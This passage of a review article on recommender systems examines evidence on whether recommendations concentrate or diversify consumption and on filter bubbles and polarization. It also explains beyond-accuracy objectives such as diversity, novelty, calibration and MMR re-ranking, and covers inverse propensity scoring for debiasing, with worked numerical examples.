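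Purchases became more concentrated under both types of recommendation, and more so with the panel based on purchases. That panel raised the Gini coefficient in 15 of the shop's 16 departments, with statistically significant increases in seven. The coefficient rose from 0.68 to 0.80 in home and pet products and did not change in clothing. Lee and Hosanagar calculated these figures by treating each subcategory, such as speakers or desktop computers, as one item. When they counted individual products instead, they found significant increases in every department. Across the shop, the best-selling subcategory's share of purchases rose from 2.2% to 5.6%.

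The evidence on individual variety is much weaker. Only 16,774 visitors bought anything, and most of them bought a single item, so the variety of their purchases can't be measured. Individual variety did not change significantly in most departments, and where it did, it rose in some and fell in others. Films showed the full paradox, with more variety for each buyer and less overall, but only 993 people bought any.

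Lee and Hosanagar also looked at which subcategories had buyers in common. In the group that saw purchase-based recommendations, the best-selling subcategory shared buyers with 61 other subcategories, compared with 43 in the group that saw none. They concluded that people were exploring more of the shop, but the same parts of it. That fits the paradox, although buyers in the first group bought about 5% more items each, which would by itself create some extra connections between subcategories.

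The paper also reports that niche products lost market share but sold more in absolute terms, which its own figures make hard to accept. With purchase-based recommendations, the share of purchases outside the top quarter of subcategories fell from 18.5% to 16.0%. Total purchases would have had to rise by about 16% to make up for that, but they rose by only about 5%. These figures imply that sales outside the top quarter fell by roughly 9%, though the paper may have counted subcategories differently in the two calculations.

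### Two years of simulated shopping and listening

Two weeks is too short to show what repeated retraining does. *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, published in February 2026, simulates two years of monthly retraining. It starts from the real purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music service Last.fm. The 1,448 Amazon items appear to be product categories, such as coffee, and the 9,254 Last.fm items are artists.

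The researchers trained eight recommenders on the first months of real data, then replaced the real users with simulated ones. Each simulated user consumed as many items per day as its real counterpart had. For each item, the user either picked from a list of 20 recommendations or chose independently. The probability of using the recommendations, called the adoption rate, was 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 or 1.

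On Amazon, higher adoption generally made collective consumption more concentrated. With SpectralCF, a method that analyses the network of links between users and items, the collective Gini coefficient after two years was 0.71 at zero adoption and 0.95 at full adoption. The average overlap between users, measured by the Jaccard index, more than doubled with SpectralCF, the matrix factorization method BPR and the neural model DCN-V2. On Last.fm, this overlap rose by at most about 15%, and it fell slightly with ItemKNN, which recommends items similar to those a user already has.

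Much of this difference was visible before the loop began. When the researchers first tested the recommenders, they recorded how much of the catalogue each one recommended to at least one user. On Amazon, SpectralCF covered 1.7% of the catalogue, or about 25 items. DCN-V2 covered 4% and BPR 7%, while the other five covered at least 39%. The three with the narrowest coverage also made users most alike. On Last.fm, DCN-V2 had the narrowest coverage and caused the largest rise in overlap, whereas SpectralCF covered 57% of the catalogue and left the distribution of listeners across artists almost unchanged.

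If everyone follows a system that recommends only 25 items, their purchases will converge even if it never retrains. The simulation does not include a recommender that trains once and stays fixed, so it cannot show how much the feedback loop added to the convergence. A company that chose its recommender by accuracy might also have avoided the problem, since the most accurate one on the Amazon data, a neural model called SGL, covered 71% of the catalogue.

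### Variety that falls without a recommender

The researchers measured individual variety with a Gini coefficient for each user, based on how evenly the user's consumption was spread over the items they had consumed. After two years, individual consumption on Last.fm was clearly more even at higher adoption rates. On Amazon the effect was mild, and some recommenders made consumption slightly less even at intermediate rates. In an October 2025 paper, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, the same group had concluded from Amazon data that the feedback loop broadens individual purchases while concentrating demand overall.

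The 2026 paper revises that conclusion because individual consumption became less even from month to month at every adoption rate. It calls the apparent gain in individual variety "illusory" and attributes the decline in evenness to the feedback loop.

However, the decline also occurred at an adoption rate of zero, where nobody took a recommendation, so the recommender cannot have caused it there. The curves for the other adoption rates had similar shapes, so there is little reason to attribute those declines to the recommender either. The recommender's effect is the difference, in the same month, between users who follow recommendations and users who do not. By that comparison, the recommenders generally made individual consumption more even, as the earlier paper had found.

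The measure may explain part of the decline. Suppose that each month a customer buys coffee twice and two items they have never bought before, once each. After one month, the three items have counts of 2, 1 and 1, and the Gini coefficient is 0.17. After 24 months, coffee has a count of 48 and 48 other items have a count of 1 each, so the coefficient is 0.48. The customer's habits have not changed, but the higher coefficient would be read as a large loss of variety. This problem arises if the counts cover a user's whole history, as the paper's definition implies, and counting each month separately would avoid it.

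The rule for independent choices could also produce a decline. A simulated user who ignores the recommender considers a set of items: 40% are currently popular with everyone, 40% come from the user's own past purchases and 20% are unfamiliar. The simulation updates this set every month, so earlier purchases influence later ones even without a recommender. The rule also gives popularity more weight as a user's consumption becomes less even, which can make that consumption even more uneven.

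This rule also affects the comparison between adoption rates. Recommendations will probably seem to increase variety when the alternative is a person who takes most of their ideas from habit and current hits. Real people might explore more or less than this. The researchers could check by comparing the simulated purchases at zero adoption with what the same customers bought in those two years, although Amazon's own recommendations will have influenced some of those purchases.

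Consumption can also become more even without becoming broader. With SpectralCF on Last.fm, users spread their listening more evenly, but mostly among artists they already played, and artists gained hardly any new listeners. Someone worried about filter bubbles would probably not count that as an improvement.

### Podcast recommendations on Spotify

Holtz and colleagues found the opposite of the diversity paradox in an experiment on Spotify. It ran for two weeks in spring 2019 and included 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. Both groups saw a row of ten suggested podcasts on the app's home screen. The control group saw the most popular podcasts among people of the same age group, gender and country. For the treatment group, a neural network chose the podcasts based on each user's music listening and demographic data.

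Personalization increased podcast streams per user by 28.9%, mainly because more people tried a podcast at all. To measure individual variety, the researchers used Shannon entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{c} s_c \ln s_c$$

where $s_c$ is the share of a user's streams in category *c*. Entropy is 0 if everything falls into one category and rises as listening spreads over more of them. Among people who played at least one podcast, it was 11.5% lower with personalized suggestions. Differences between users, measured by how far each person's mix of categories was from the average mix, rose by 6.0%.

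Personalized suggestions were almost bound to increase the differences between users' listening, because control users of the same age group, gender and country all saw the same ten popular podcasts. Holtz and colleagues attribute the conflict with Lee and Hosanagar to differences in algorithms, settings and measures. The baseline probably matters just as much. The retail experiment compared recommendations with an empty space, while the Spotify experiment compared them with popularity lists. In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation, that difference was enough to reverse the effect on concentration.

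The fall in individual variety is less certain than its size suggests. The people who played podcasts only because of the personalized suggestions played about 1.5 each. For someone who plays a single podcast, entropy depends only on how many categories that podcast belongs to. The entropy is 0 if the podcast is labelled only as comedy and 0.69 if it is labelled as comedy and music. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell how much of the difference came from podcasts with fewer labels.

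The comparison also involves different groups of people, because personalization led some users to try a podcast who otherwise would not have. The researchers therefore estimated the effect on users who would have played a podcast in either group. Entropy also fell for these users, by 0.07. The newcomers therefore probably do not explain the whole result, but the problem with labels remains.

Personalization also increased streams by 10.5% and reduced entropy by 3.3% outside the home screen, where the suggestions did not appear. Holtz and colleagues suggest that recommendations may have influenced users' preferences. A simpler explanation is that people found a podcast on the home screen and later returned to it through search or their library, which would require no change in their preferences.

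### Who follows recommendations

Another Spotify study covers far more listening but has no comparable control group. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, analysed about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million users in July 2019. They represented each song as a vector, so that songs which often appear in the same playlists lie close together, and measured how similar a user's songs were to the user's average song:

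$$GS(u) = \frac{1}{\sum_j w_j}\sum_j w_j \cos(s_j, \mu_u)$$

Here $s_j$ is the vector of song *j*, $w_j$ is the number of times the user played it, and $\mu_u$ is the average of the user's song vectors, weighted by plays. A high score means narrow listening. Unlike the Gini coefficient or entropy calculated over songs, this score depends on how similar the songs are. Someone who splits their plays evenly between two Beatles songs scores higher than someone who splits them evenly between a funk song and a Gregorian chant.

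Anderson and colleagues found that the music people chose themselves was usually much more varied than the music that algorithms or playlist editors chose for them. Users whose listening became more varied over time tended to move away from music chosen for them.

This does not establish that recommendations narrow people's listening. Programmed listening includes radio stations built around one song, and a person who starts one has asked for similar music. People might use programmed playlists while working or exercising, when they want a consistent sound, and search for music themselves when they feel curious. The difference would then reflect what people wanted at the time. The study's randomized experiment compared how users with narrow and broad tastes respond to recommendations, but it did not test whether recommendations change the breadth of listening.

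An earlier study, *Exploring the Filter Bubble* (2014), came to a more favourable conclusion about following recommendations. Nguyen, Hui and colleagues tracked users of the film site MovieLens over time and used descriptive tags to measure the variety of films. The recommendations became slightly narrower, but users who watched what the site recommended narrowed their viewing less than users who ignored it. Here too, people decided for themselves whether to follow recommendations, and those who did may have been more curious to begin with.

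The two studies also make different comparisons. Anderson and colleagues compare two kinds of listening, often by the same person, while Nguyen and colleagues compare two kinds of people. The films recommended to a user could be less varied than the films they find alone, yet that user could still end up with a wider range than someone who never uses recommendations. The findings are therefore compatible, and neither study shows what would have happened to the same users without a recommender.

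The effect may also differ between users. *Follow the guides* (2021), a study of music streaming, divides listeners into four groups according to how they use recommendations. It found that suggestions by algorithms and by human editors could push variety in opposite directions, depending on the group. It also compared users' listening with French radio. The stations generally repeated songs more than listeners did, but often played more songs by less popular artists. A listener who switched from radio to streaming could therefore hear a wider range of songs but fewer of the less popular artists.

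None of these studies fully tests for a filter bubble, which is a narrowing of what the system *shows*. The Spotify and retailer data record what people played or bought, and a listener with narrow habits may have ignored a wide range of suggestions. Nguyen and colleagues come closest because they examined the recommendations as well as what people watched.

The experiments also give little information about the feedback loop, because both measure the first effect of a recommendation much better than the effect of training on users' responses. Spotify calculated its podcast suggestions once, before the experiment, and stopped showing them after a user played or followed a podcast. The retailer updated its recommendations every three days, but 77% of the visitors in the experiment saw none, so most of the new data probably came from people the recommendations had not influenced.

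### Political polarization

A fall in variety need not lead to political polarization, though it is often treated as a step towards it. Polarization means that political groups move further apart in their views or grow more hostile to each other. A person can listen only to comedy podcasts without becoming more hostile to anyone, and someone who reads news from every side can still come to despise one of them. Holtz and colleagues suggest that their method might give similar results for political content, but they had no data on the podcasts' political leanings.

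Several experiments have measured political attitudes directly. Academics and Meta ran the largest on Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns, around the 2020 US election. In *Like-minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues reduced content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for a random subset of 23,377 Facebook users. These users saw more content from the other side, but the researchers detected no effect on any of eight measures of attitudes, including hostility towards the other party and ideological extremity.

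In another 2023 paper from the collaboration, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with posts in reverse chronological order for three months. On Facebook, people saw more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Users spent much less time on both platforms, but their polarization did not change significantly.

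In 2025, Liu, Hu and colleagues published four experiments on video recommendations with nearly 9,000 participants. The co-authors included Chaney and Stewart, who had earlier simulated algorithmic confounding. The team built a site that resembled YouTube and made some participants' recommendations more politically one-sided. This had little effect on participants' opinions about policy. Controlling the recommendations made the test strong, but exposure was too brief to rule out effects that build up over years.

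These results are good evidence that a narrower range of political sources does not quickly polarize the people who see it, but weaker evidence about effects on whole societies. The experiments changed what some individuals saw while their friends, the news media and politicians carried on as before. If feeds change how politicians campaign or what publishers produce, everyone in the experiment would be affected, including the control group.

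The tone of posts may have more influence than the range of sources. In a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 US election campaign, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move posts that expressed hostility to political opponents, or support for undemocratic actions, up or down in people's feeds. Seeing fewer of these posts warmed participants' feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more cooled them by a similar amount. The effect was small, but it appeared within days.

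A feed can also change opinions without increasing polarization. In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on several current issues, but their hostility towards the other party did not change significantly. Switching in the opposite direction had no comparable effect. The researchers found that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and that they kept following them after it was switched off, so removing the algorithm did not restore the feed they would have had without it.

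## Objectives beyond accuracy

Designers train most of the systems described so far to predict what a user will click, watch or buy, so these systems widen or narrow people's viewing only as a side effect. Designers can also seek variety deliberately by combining accurate prediction with beyond-accuracy objectives, which are goals such as diversity, novelty, serendipity or coverage. Researchers have proposed many such objectives since the early 2000s, but have found it much harder to decide how much accuracy to give up for them.

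### The limits of accuracy

By 2004, research on predicting ratings seemed to be approaching a limit. *Evaluating Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (Herlocker, Konstan and colleagues, 2004) reported that many new algorithms predicted film ratings with an average error of about 0.73 on a five-point scale, and that older algorithms did about as well when properly tuned. One likely reason is that people rate the same film differently at different times, which limits how accurate any prediction can be. Herlocker and colleagues also doubted that users would notice an improvement of 0.01 in average error.

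Accurate recommendations can also be useless. Herlocker and colleagues give the example of a grocery shop that recommends bananas to every shopper who has none in their basket. The prediction is very accurate because almost everyone buys bananas, but shoppers already know about them and have usually decided not to buy any that day. Offline tests favour such recommendations because an item that the user would have found without help still counts as a success.

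Extra accuracy may matter little even when the recommendations are not obvious. Herlocker and colleagues cite a study of search engines in which people who used a more accurate engine were about as successful at their tasks as people who used a basic one. The study's researchers believed that people could quickly find a good result in a list of ten, whether the list contained three relevant documents or five.

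McNee, Riedl and Konstan (2006), in *Being Accurate Is Not Enough*, went further and called the field's narrow focus on accuracy misguided and even detrimental. Their arguments were informal, but the view spread. In the preface to a 2012 workshop, Amatriain, Castells and colleagues, some of them at Netflix and LinkedIn, described a general consensus that measuring error in predicted ratings was far from enough to evaluate a recommender.

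### A test with 2,125 readers

Ziegler, McNee and colleagues (2005), in *Improving Recommendation Lists Through Topic Diversification*, tested whether readers would prefer lists that were more varied but less accurate. They had noticed that Amazon often filled a customer's list with books by a single author, who in one researcher's case was Robert Heinlein.

They worked with members of BookCrossing, a site for exchanging books. For each member, they took the 50 books that a recommender ranked highest, kept the top one, and filled the other nine places one at a time. At each step they ranked the remaining books by how much they differed from those already chosen, using Amazon's subject categories, and combined the two rankings:

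$$\text{combined position} = (1-\Theta)\times\text{relevance position} + \Theta\times\text{dissimilarity position}$$

The book with the lowest combined position came next. Setting Θ to 0 leaves the original list unchanged, and a higher Θ gives more weight to variety. Each of the 2,125 participants saw one list, generated by either user-based collaborative filtering, which relies on similar users, or item-based collaborative filtering, which relies on similarities between items. Each method used six values of Θ from 0 to 0.9, so about 177 people saw each version.

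With item-based recommendations, satisfaction with the whole list peaked at Θ = 0.4, and at 0.9 it was lower than with no diversification. With user-based recommendations, diversification had no measurable effect on satisfaction. For both kinds, readers generally rated the individual books lower as Θ rose, so satisfaction with a list did not simply follow the ratings of its books. The lists changed little up to Θ = 0.4, with at most three of the ten books replaced on average.

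This evidence is suggestive but not strong. The item-based improvement was significant only at a lenient threshold (p < 0.1), and participants judged the lists without reading the books. Readers rated their interest in individual books from 1 to 4, and the researchers recorded any book a reader had already read as a 5. If the averages included those 5s, some of the apparent loss of accuracy may have come from the varied lists containing fewer familiar books.

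### Four measures and their loopholes

*Diversity, serendipity, novelty, and coverage* (Kaminskas and Bridge, 2016) surveys four of the objectives that researchers have added to accuracy. Researchers measure each objective with several formulas, and a recommender can score well on any of them without helping the user.

Diversity usually means how different the items in one list are from each other. If $s(i,j)$ is the similarity of two items, from 0 to 1, the diversity of a list *L* with *N* items is the average dissimilarity over all pairs:

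$$\text{diversity}(L) = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1 - s(i,j)\bigr)$$

Ziegler and colleagues used a related measure, intra-list similarity, which adds up the similarities of all pairs of items in a list. Ten films from ten genres would count as diverse on either measure even if the user hated all of them. Both measures also depend on how the designer defines similarity. Amazon's categories grouped some authors by the first letter of their surnames, so two science-fiction novels could count as more alike because both authors' surnames began with G. Dokoupil, Boratto and Peska note that researchers have developed many ways to measure and increase diversity but still have a limited understanding of how users perceive it.

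Novelty is about whether the user already knows the items. Services rarely have that information, so a common formula uses popularity instead:

$$\text{novelty}(L) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in L} -\log_2\frac{n_i}{|U|}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of users who have consumed item *i*, and $|U|$ is the total number of users. A film that half the users have watched scores 1, and a film that one user in 1,024 has watched scores 10. But a high-scoring item isn't necessarily new to a particular user, or good. A jazz enthusiast may already know every obscure record on the list, and some films are obscure because they are bad.

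A serendipitous recommendation is a pleasant surprise. Herlocker and colleagues distinguish it from a merely novel one with the example of a film by the user's favourite director. The user may not have heard of the film, but would probably have found it anyway. One way to measure serendipity is to compare the list with a set *B* of obvious recommendations, such as the current bestsellers:

$$\text{serendipity}(L) = \frac{\text{number of useful items in } L \text{ that are not in } B}{N}$$

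A designer can raise this score by choosing a smaller *B*, without changing any recommendations. The formula also needs a way to tell which items are useful. If the test counts only items the user later consumed, it again leaves out good items the user never came across.

Herlocker and colleagues describe another approach, which divides the probability that this user will like an item by the probability that an average user will, and sorts items by the result. This removes the bananas, but it can also favour items the user is unlikely to like. Suppose Ana has a 90% chance of liking one film, compared with 60% for the average user, and a 5% chance of liking another, compared with 1%. The ratios are 1.5 and 5, so the film Ana will almost certainly dislike ranks first.

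Catalogue coverage describes the whole system. It is the share of the catalogue *I* that appears in at least one user's list:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\bigl|\bigcup_u L_u\bigr|}{|I|}$$

A service with a million users could reach 100% coverage by recommending each neglected film to one person, but viewing would be almost as concentrated as before. Full coverage is also not desirable if some items interest nobody. Herlocker and colleagues point out that a good algorithm would never recommend those items, so they advise reporting coverage together with accuracy.

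### Calibration

*Calibrated Recommendations*, a 2018 paper by Steck, a researcher at Netflix, proposed that recommendations should be calibrated, meaning that a list reflects a user's interests in the same proportions as their history. Someone who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films should get about seven romances in a list of ten.

A recommender trained for accuracy may list ten romances for a user who chooses romances 70% of the time and action films 30% of the time. If it has only these proportions to go on, guessing "romance" every time will be right 70% of the time, while guessing each genre in proportion will be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Information about individual films may not change this. In data from MovieLens, Steck found that the most popular film in a genre was about 2.1 times as likely to be watched as the tenth. This user is 2.3 times as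 likely to choose a romance as an action film, so even the tenth romance is more likely to be watched than the most popular action film.

Steck measures miscalibration with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$C_{KL} = \sum_g p(g)\,\ln\frac{p(g)}{\tilde q(g)}, \qquad \tilde q(g) = 0.99\,q(g) + 0.01\,p(g)$$

where $p(g)$ is genre *g*'s share of the user's history and $q(g)$ is its share of the list. The small adjustment to *q* prevents division by zero when a genre is missing.

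| Romances and action films in the list | Miscalibration |
|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 1.13 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.028 |
| 7 and 3 | 0 |
| 6 and 4 | 0.021 |

The metric penalizes leaving out a genre far more than getting its share slightly wrong. But it ignores how good the films are, so for a user whose viewing is 70% romance and 30% action, a list of the seven worst romances and the three worst action films would get a perfect score.

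Calibration also treats the user's history as a record of their interests, although earlier recommendations helped produce it. If a service showed someone mostly romances for a year, a calibrated list would preserve that imbalance. Steck warns that calibration can keep people in a filter bubble, and suggests adding some genres from outside the user's history to the target. The designer must then decide how much to add.

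### Choosing three films out of five

Designers usually pursue these objectives by re-ranking, in which one model scores the candidates for relevance and a second step builds the list. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed a version for search results and text summaries. It adds one item at a time, and each time picks the item with the highest value of

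$$(1-\lambda)\times\text{relevance} + \lambda\times\text{dissimilarity}$$

Here dissimilarity is 1 minus the item's similarity to the most similar item already on the list. Carbonell and Goldstein subtract similarity instead, which gives the same order. *A Comparison of Calibrated and Intent-Aware Recommendations* (Kaya and Bridge, 2019) describes the same kind of weighted sum for calibrated lists, with calibration in place of dissimilarity.

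Suppose a service has five candidates for Ana, who likes thrillers, and room for three.

| | Relevance | Similarity to Heist II | to Heist III | to Spy II | to Comedy | to Musical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heist II | 0.90 | – | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Heist III | 0.85 | 0.9 | – | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Spy II | 0.80 | 0.7 | 0.7 | – | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Comedy | 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | – | 0.2 |
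| Musical | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | – |

Ana gets the three thrillers if the ranking uses relevance alone. When λ is 0.4, Heist II still goes first, because there is nothing yet to compare it with. For second place, Heist III scores 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.55, Spy II and Musical both score 0.60, and Comedy wins with 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.64. For third place, Musical drops to 0.56 because it is slightly similar to Comedy, so Spy II wins with 0.60.

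| λ | Films chosen | Total relevance | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Heist II, Heist III, Spy II | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| 0.33 to 0.44 | Heist II, Comedy, Spy II | 2.30 | 0.53 |
| Above 0.44 | Heist II, Comedy, Musical | 1.90 | 0.80 |

Raising λ from 0.3 to 0.5 replaces two of the three films. Which list is best for Ana depends on whether she always wants a thriller. If she does, the comedy wastes a place. If she wants something else one evening in five, a list of three thrillers has nothing for her that evening, while the comedy might suit her. The relevance scores show how likely she is to enjoy each film, but not whether she would turn down all the thrillers on the same evening.

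### Who sets the weight?

Designers choose λ, and Steck's experiments on MovieLens data show how much the results depend on that choice. Recall is the share of withheld viewings that the recommender finds.

| λ | Recall, top 10 | Miscalibration, top 10 | Recall, top 50 | Miscalibration, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.209 | 0.677 | 0.464 | 0.185 |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.274 | 0.464 | 0.141 |
| 0.9 | 0.146 | 0.084 | 0.460 | 0.061 |
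| 0.99 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.417 | 0.009 |

A moderate weight of λ = 0.5 reduces miscalibration in the top ten by 60% and recall by only 5%. Steck's default was 0.99, which cuts recall by more than half, and he explained the choice by saying that calibration is an important property. The table does not show whether users would agree. They might prefer the calibrated list despite its lower recall, because recall measures only how well the list matches an old log.

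A weight that works well for one system may not suit another. If every relevance score in Ana's example were doubled, the relevance ranking would not change, but the comedy would not make the list until λ reached 0.5. Ziegler and colleagues found a similar dependence in practice. The best weight was about 0.4 with one algorithm, but there was no clear best weight with the other, even though both were tested on the same books from the same readers' site.

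An experiment could determine the weight by randomly assigning different values to users, but someone still has to choose the measure of success. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) describes such a choice at Spotify, whose home page mixes music and podcasts. Steck's method bases the target mix on what the user has played in the past, which is mostly music. The new system estimates which mix makes the user most likely to play something, given the time of day, the device and past listening. It tries a different mix 1.5% of the time to keep learning.

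In a live test against a version of Steck's method based on 90 days of listening, the rate at which displayed podcasts led to plays rose by 36.6%. The rate for all content rose by 3.93%, and total listening time rose by 1.28%. This is good evidence that people were more interested in podcasts than their listening history suggested, though Feijer and colleagues do not report the length of the test or the uncertainty of the results. The test compared two ways of choosing the mix, so it does not show whether calibration is better than no calibration.

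The Spotify system also uses calibration for a different purpose. Steck wanted to protect a user's lesser interests from a system that optimizes accuracy, while Spotify's system targets whichever mix produces the most plays, even if that mix had no podcasts. Feijer and colleagues acknowledge that they optimize short-term engagement, and plan to include long-term satisfaction in future.

Short-term engagement and long-term loyalty may call for different weights. In the Spotify podcast experiment by Holtz and colleagues, personalized suggestions increased plays but reduced the variety of each person's listening, so a team that judged success by plays would probably accept less variety. But Anderson and colleagues found that Spotify users with more varied listening were more likely to stay and to become paying subscribers. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because people who love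 music both listen widely and keep their subscriptions. Neither study randomly varied diversity itself and measured whether people stayed.

People other than designers could help choose a recommender system's goals. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) observes that designers still decide a system's goals and how to evaluate it, even when they study users carefully, and proposes designing systems together with the people they affect. People could also vote, although designers would still have to decide what they vote on. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) discusses social choice, the theory of combining many people's preferences into one decision, but warns that people may misstate their preferences to get the recommendations they want.

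### Criticism from within the field

Twenty years after Herlocker and colleagues' work, most researchers still judge recommenders by how well they match old data. Said, Pera and Ekstrand argue in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025) that the field has replaced its error measures without changing this approach. They cite a review of papers on evaluation from 2017 to 2022, in which 32% of the papers used a single measure and more than 70% used three or fewer.

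Said and colleagues mainly object that a test on past behaviour checks whether a model can find what people already found, not whether it can help them find something better. They also question how much the reported gains in accuracy mean, because most studies report a single run and different software packages can give quite different results for the same algorithm. Some of this variation is larger than the improvements researchers claim. Said and colleagues also blame publication incentives, and report that reviewers have objected to their work on users because it did not improve an algorithm.

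Their claim that measures of diversity, novelty and fairness remain rare is weaker than the rest of their case. They cite the 2016 survey by Kaminskas and Bridge, which is too old to show what researchers do now, and its abstract describes the field as moving towards a wider range of objectives. A recommender can also score well on diversity or novelty without helping anyone, so using more of these measures would not by itself meet their main objection.

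There are good reasons to keep accuracy central. In the survey by Ziegler and colleagues, people who gave the individual books higher ratings also tended to be more satisfied with the list. A recommender also has to predict well to diversify well, because it can only replace Heist III with a comedy Ana will enjoy if it can tell which comedies she enjoys. Aridor, Chou and colleagues found that improved algorithms on Netflix moved viewing away from the biggest hits while total viewing rose. Finally, anyone can rerun an offline accuracy test on a public dataset, while Said and colleagues concede that research with real users takes more time and may need more resources.

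These arguments for predicting what users will like rest on the assumption that giving people what they like makes them better off. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) challenge that assumption. They argue that researchers usually justify recommenders as a way to satisfy users' preferences, but have no coherent account of how preferences relate to choices or to welfare. In their view, the field relies on economic theories that decades of behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted.

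Each of those links can fail. Ana may play a fourth episode at midnight because it started automatically, so her choice is weak evidence of her preferences. Or she may want to watch it but regret it in the morning, so that satisfying her preference did not make her better off. If recommendations also change what people want, designers have to decide whether to satisfy the preferences users had before or the ones they have now. A system judged by users' current preferences could do well by shifting those preferences toward what it offers.

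A defender of current practice could reply that clicks and viewing are at least users' own decisions. A designer who sets them aside must rely on another idea of what is good for users, which may be mistaken or may happen to suit the company. This concern is serious, but designers already make such judgements when they choose λ, and an explicit standard would be easier to criticize. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) proposes such a standard for travel, with welfare criteria for deciding when to make a recommendation, but tests it only in simulations.

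Researchers can also measure what people want before a recommender influences them. In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) first measured participants' preferences and then gave them choices with personalized recommendations. When the algorithm served only the participant's interests, people chose options that were worth more to them according to those earlier measurements. Measuring preferences first is much easier in a controlled experiment than on a streaming service, where many of the best recommendations are for things the user has never heard of.

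## Correcting training and evaluation for the system's own influence

A streaming service that cannot measure what people wanted before it began recommending has to rely on its log of their responses, which its recommendations have influenced. Since the early 2010s, researchers have adapted methods from causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of interventions, to correct for this influence. Most of these methods give extra weight to responses that the system made unlikely.

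### Weighting responses by propensity

Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, compare showing someone a film to giving a patient a drug. If doctors give a drug mainly to patients who would have recovered anyway, it will look too successful. A service that shows films mainly to likely fans has the same problem. The remedy starts from the propensity $P_{u,i}$, the probability that the log contains user *u*'s response to item *i*, and divides each observed value by it:

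$$\hat{R}_{\text{IPS}} = \frac{1}{U \cdot I}\sum_{(u,i)\ \text{observed}} \frac{\delta_{u,i}}{P_{u,i}}$$

IPS stands for inverse propensity scoring, *U* and *I* are the numbers of users and items, and $\delta_{u,i}$ is the quantity being averaged, such as the error in a predicted rating. Each user-item pair enters the log with probability *P* and gets weight 1/*P* if it does, so its average weight is 1.

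Suppose a service has 1,000 users and two films. 80% of the users see Heist and 10% see Western, and everyone who sees a film rates it. A recommender's predicted ratings are off by 0.5 stars for Heist and by 2 stars for Western.

| | Heist | Western | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users (the truth) | 1,000 × 0.5 | 1,000 × 2 | 2,500 / 2,000 = 1.25 |
| Naive average of observed ratings | 800 × 0.5 | 100 × 2 | 600 / 900 = 0.67 |
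| Corrected average | 800 × 0.5 / 0.8 | 100 × 2 / 0.1 | 2,500 / 2,000 = 1.25 |

The naive average makes the recommender look almost twice as accurate as it is, because most of the ratings are for the film it predicts well.

The corrected average is right only on average over many possible logs. If 110 people happened to see Western instead of 100, it would come out at 1.35. When users' viewings are independent, its variance is

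$$\frac{1}{(U \cdot I)^2}\sum_{u,i}\delta_{u,i}^2\,\frac{1-P_{u,i}}{P_{u,i}}$$

In the example, this gives a standard deviation of 0.095, compared with about 0.014 for the naive average. Nearly all of it comes from the Western. If that film reached only 1% of users, the standard deviation would rise to 0.31, and an estimate from a single log could be far off.

Analysts can reduce the variance by accepting some bias. One way is to divide by the total of the weights instead of the number of pairs, which changes the 1.35 to 1.29. Another is clipping, which raises any propensity below a chosen floor to that floor. A floor of 0.2 halves the standard deviation in the example, but it lowers the expected result to 0.75, most of the way back to the naive figure.

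Schnabel and colleagues tested the estimator on a table of film ratings that they had filled in completely, so they knew the right answers. They hid 95% of the ratings, making a one-star rating 64 times less likely to remain visible than a four- or five-star one. One set of predictions gave five stars to some one-star films. Another gave five stars to the same number of four-star films, which is a less serious error. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 respectively. The naive estimates were 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse predictions look better, while the corrected estimates matched the true values.

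The same weights can also be used in training. Schnabel and colleagues divided each squared error in matrix factorization by its propensity and tested the trained model on ratings of randomly chosen items. On the song ratings in Yahoo!R3, the average squared error fell from 1.89 to 0.99. On Coat, in which 290 paid participants shopped for a coat in a simulated online store, it fell from 1.20 to 1.09.

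The results on the two datasets probably differ largely because the researchers estimated the propensities differently. For Yahoo!R3, they compared the ratings that users volunteered with a small sample of ratings for random songs. If one-star ratings made up half of the random sample but only a tenth of the volunteered ratings, people would be one-fifth as likely as average to rate a song they would give one star. The corrected model therefore had information from random exposure that the ordinary model lacked. For Coat, the researchers used only recorded features such as a shopper's age and a coat's type, and the error fell by 9%. A service without random data should expect a result closer to Coat's.

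Ratings of randomly chosen items are a much better test than an ordinary log, but they have limits too. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) warn in *Debias Can be Unreliable* that the evaluation of debiasing methods can itself be biased. One difficulty is that the ten random songs each Yahoo user rated are unlikely to include the few that a recommender would pick from a large catalogue. A model can predict ratings better on average without producing a better list.

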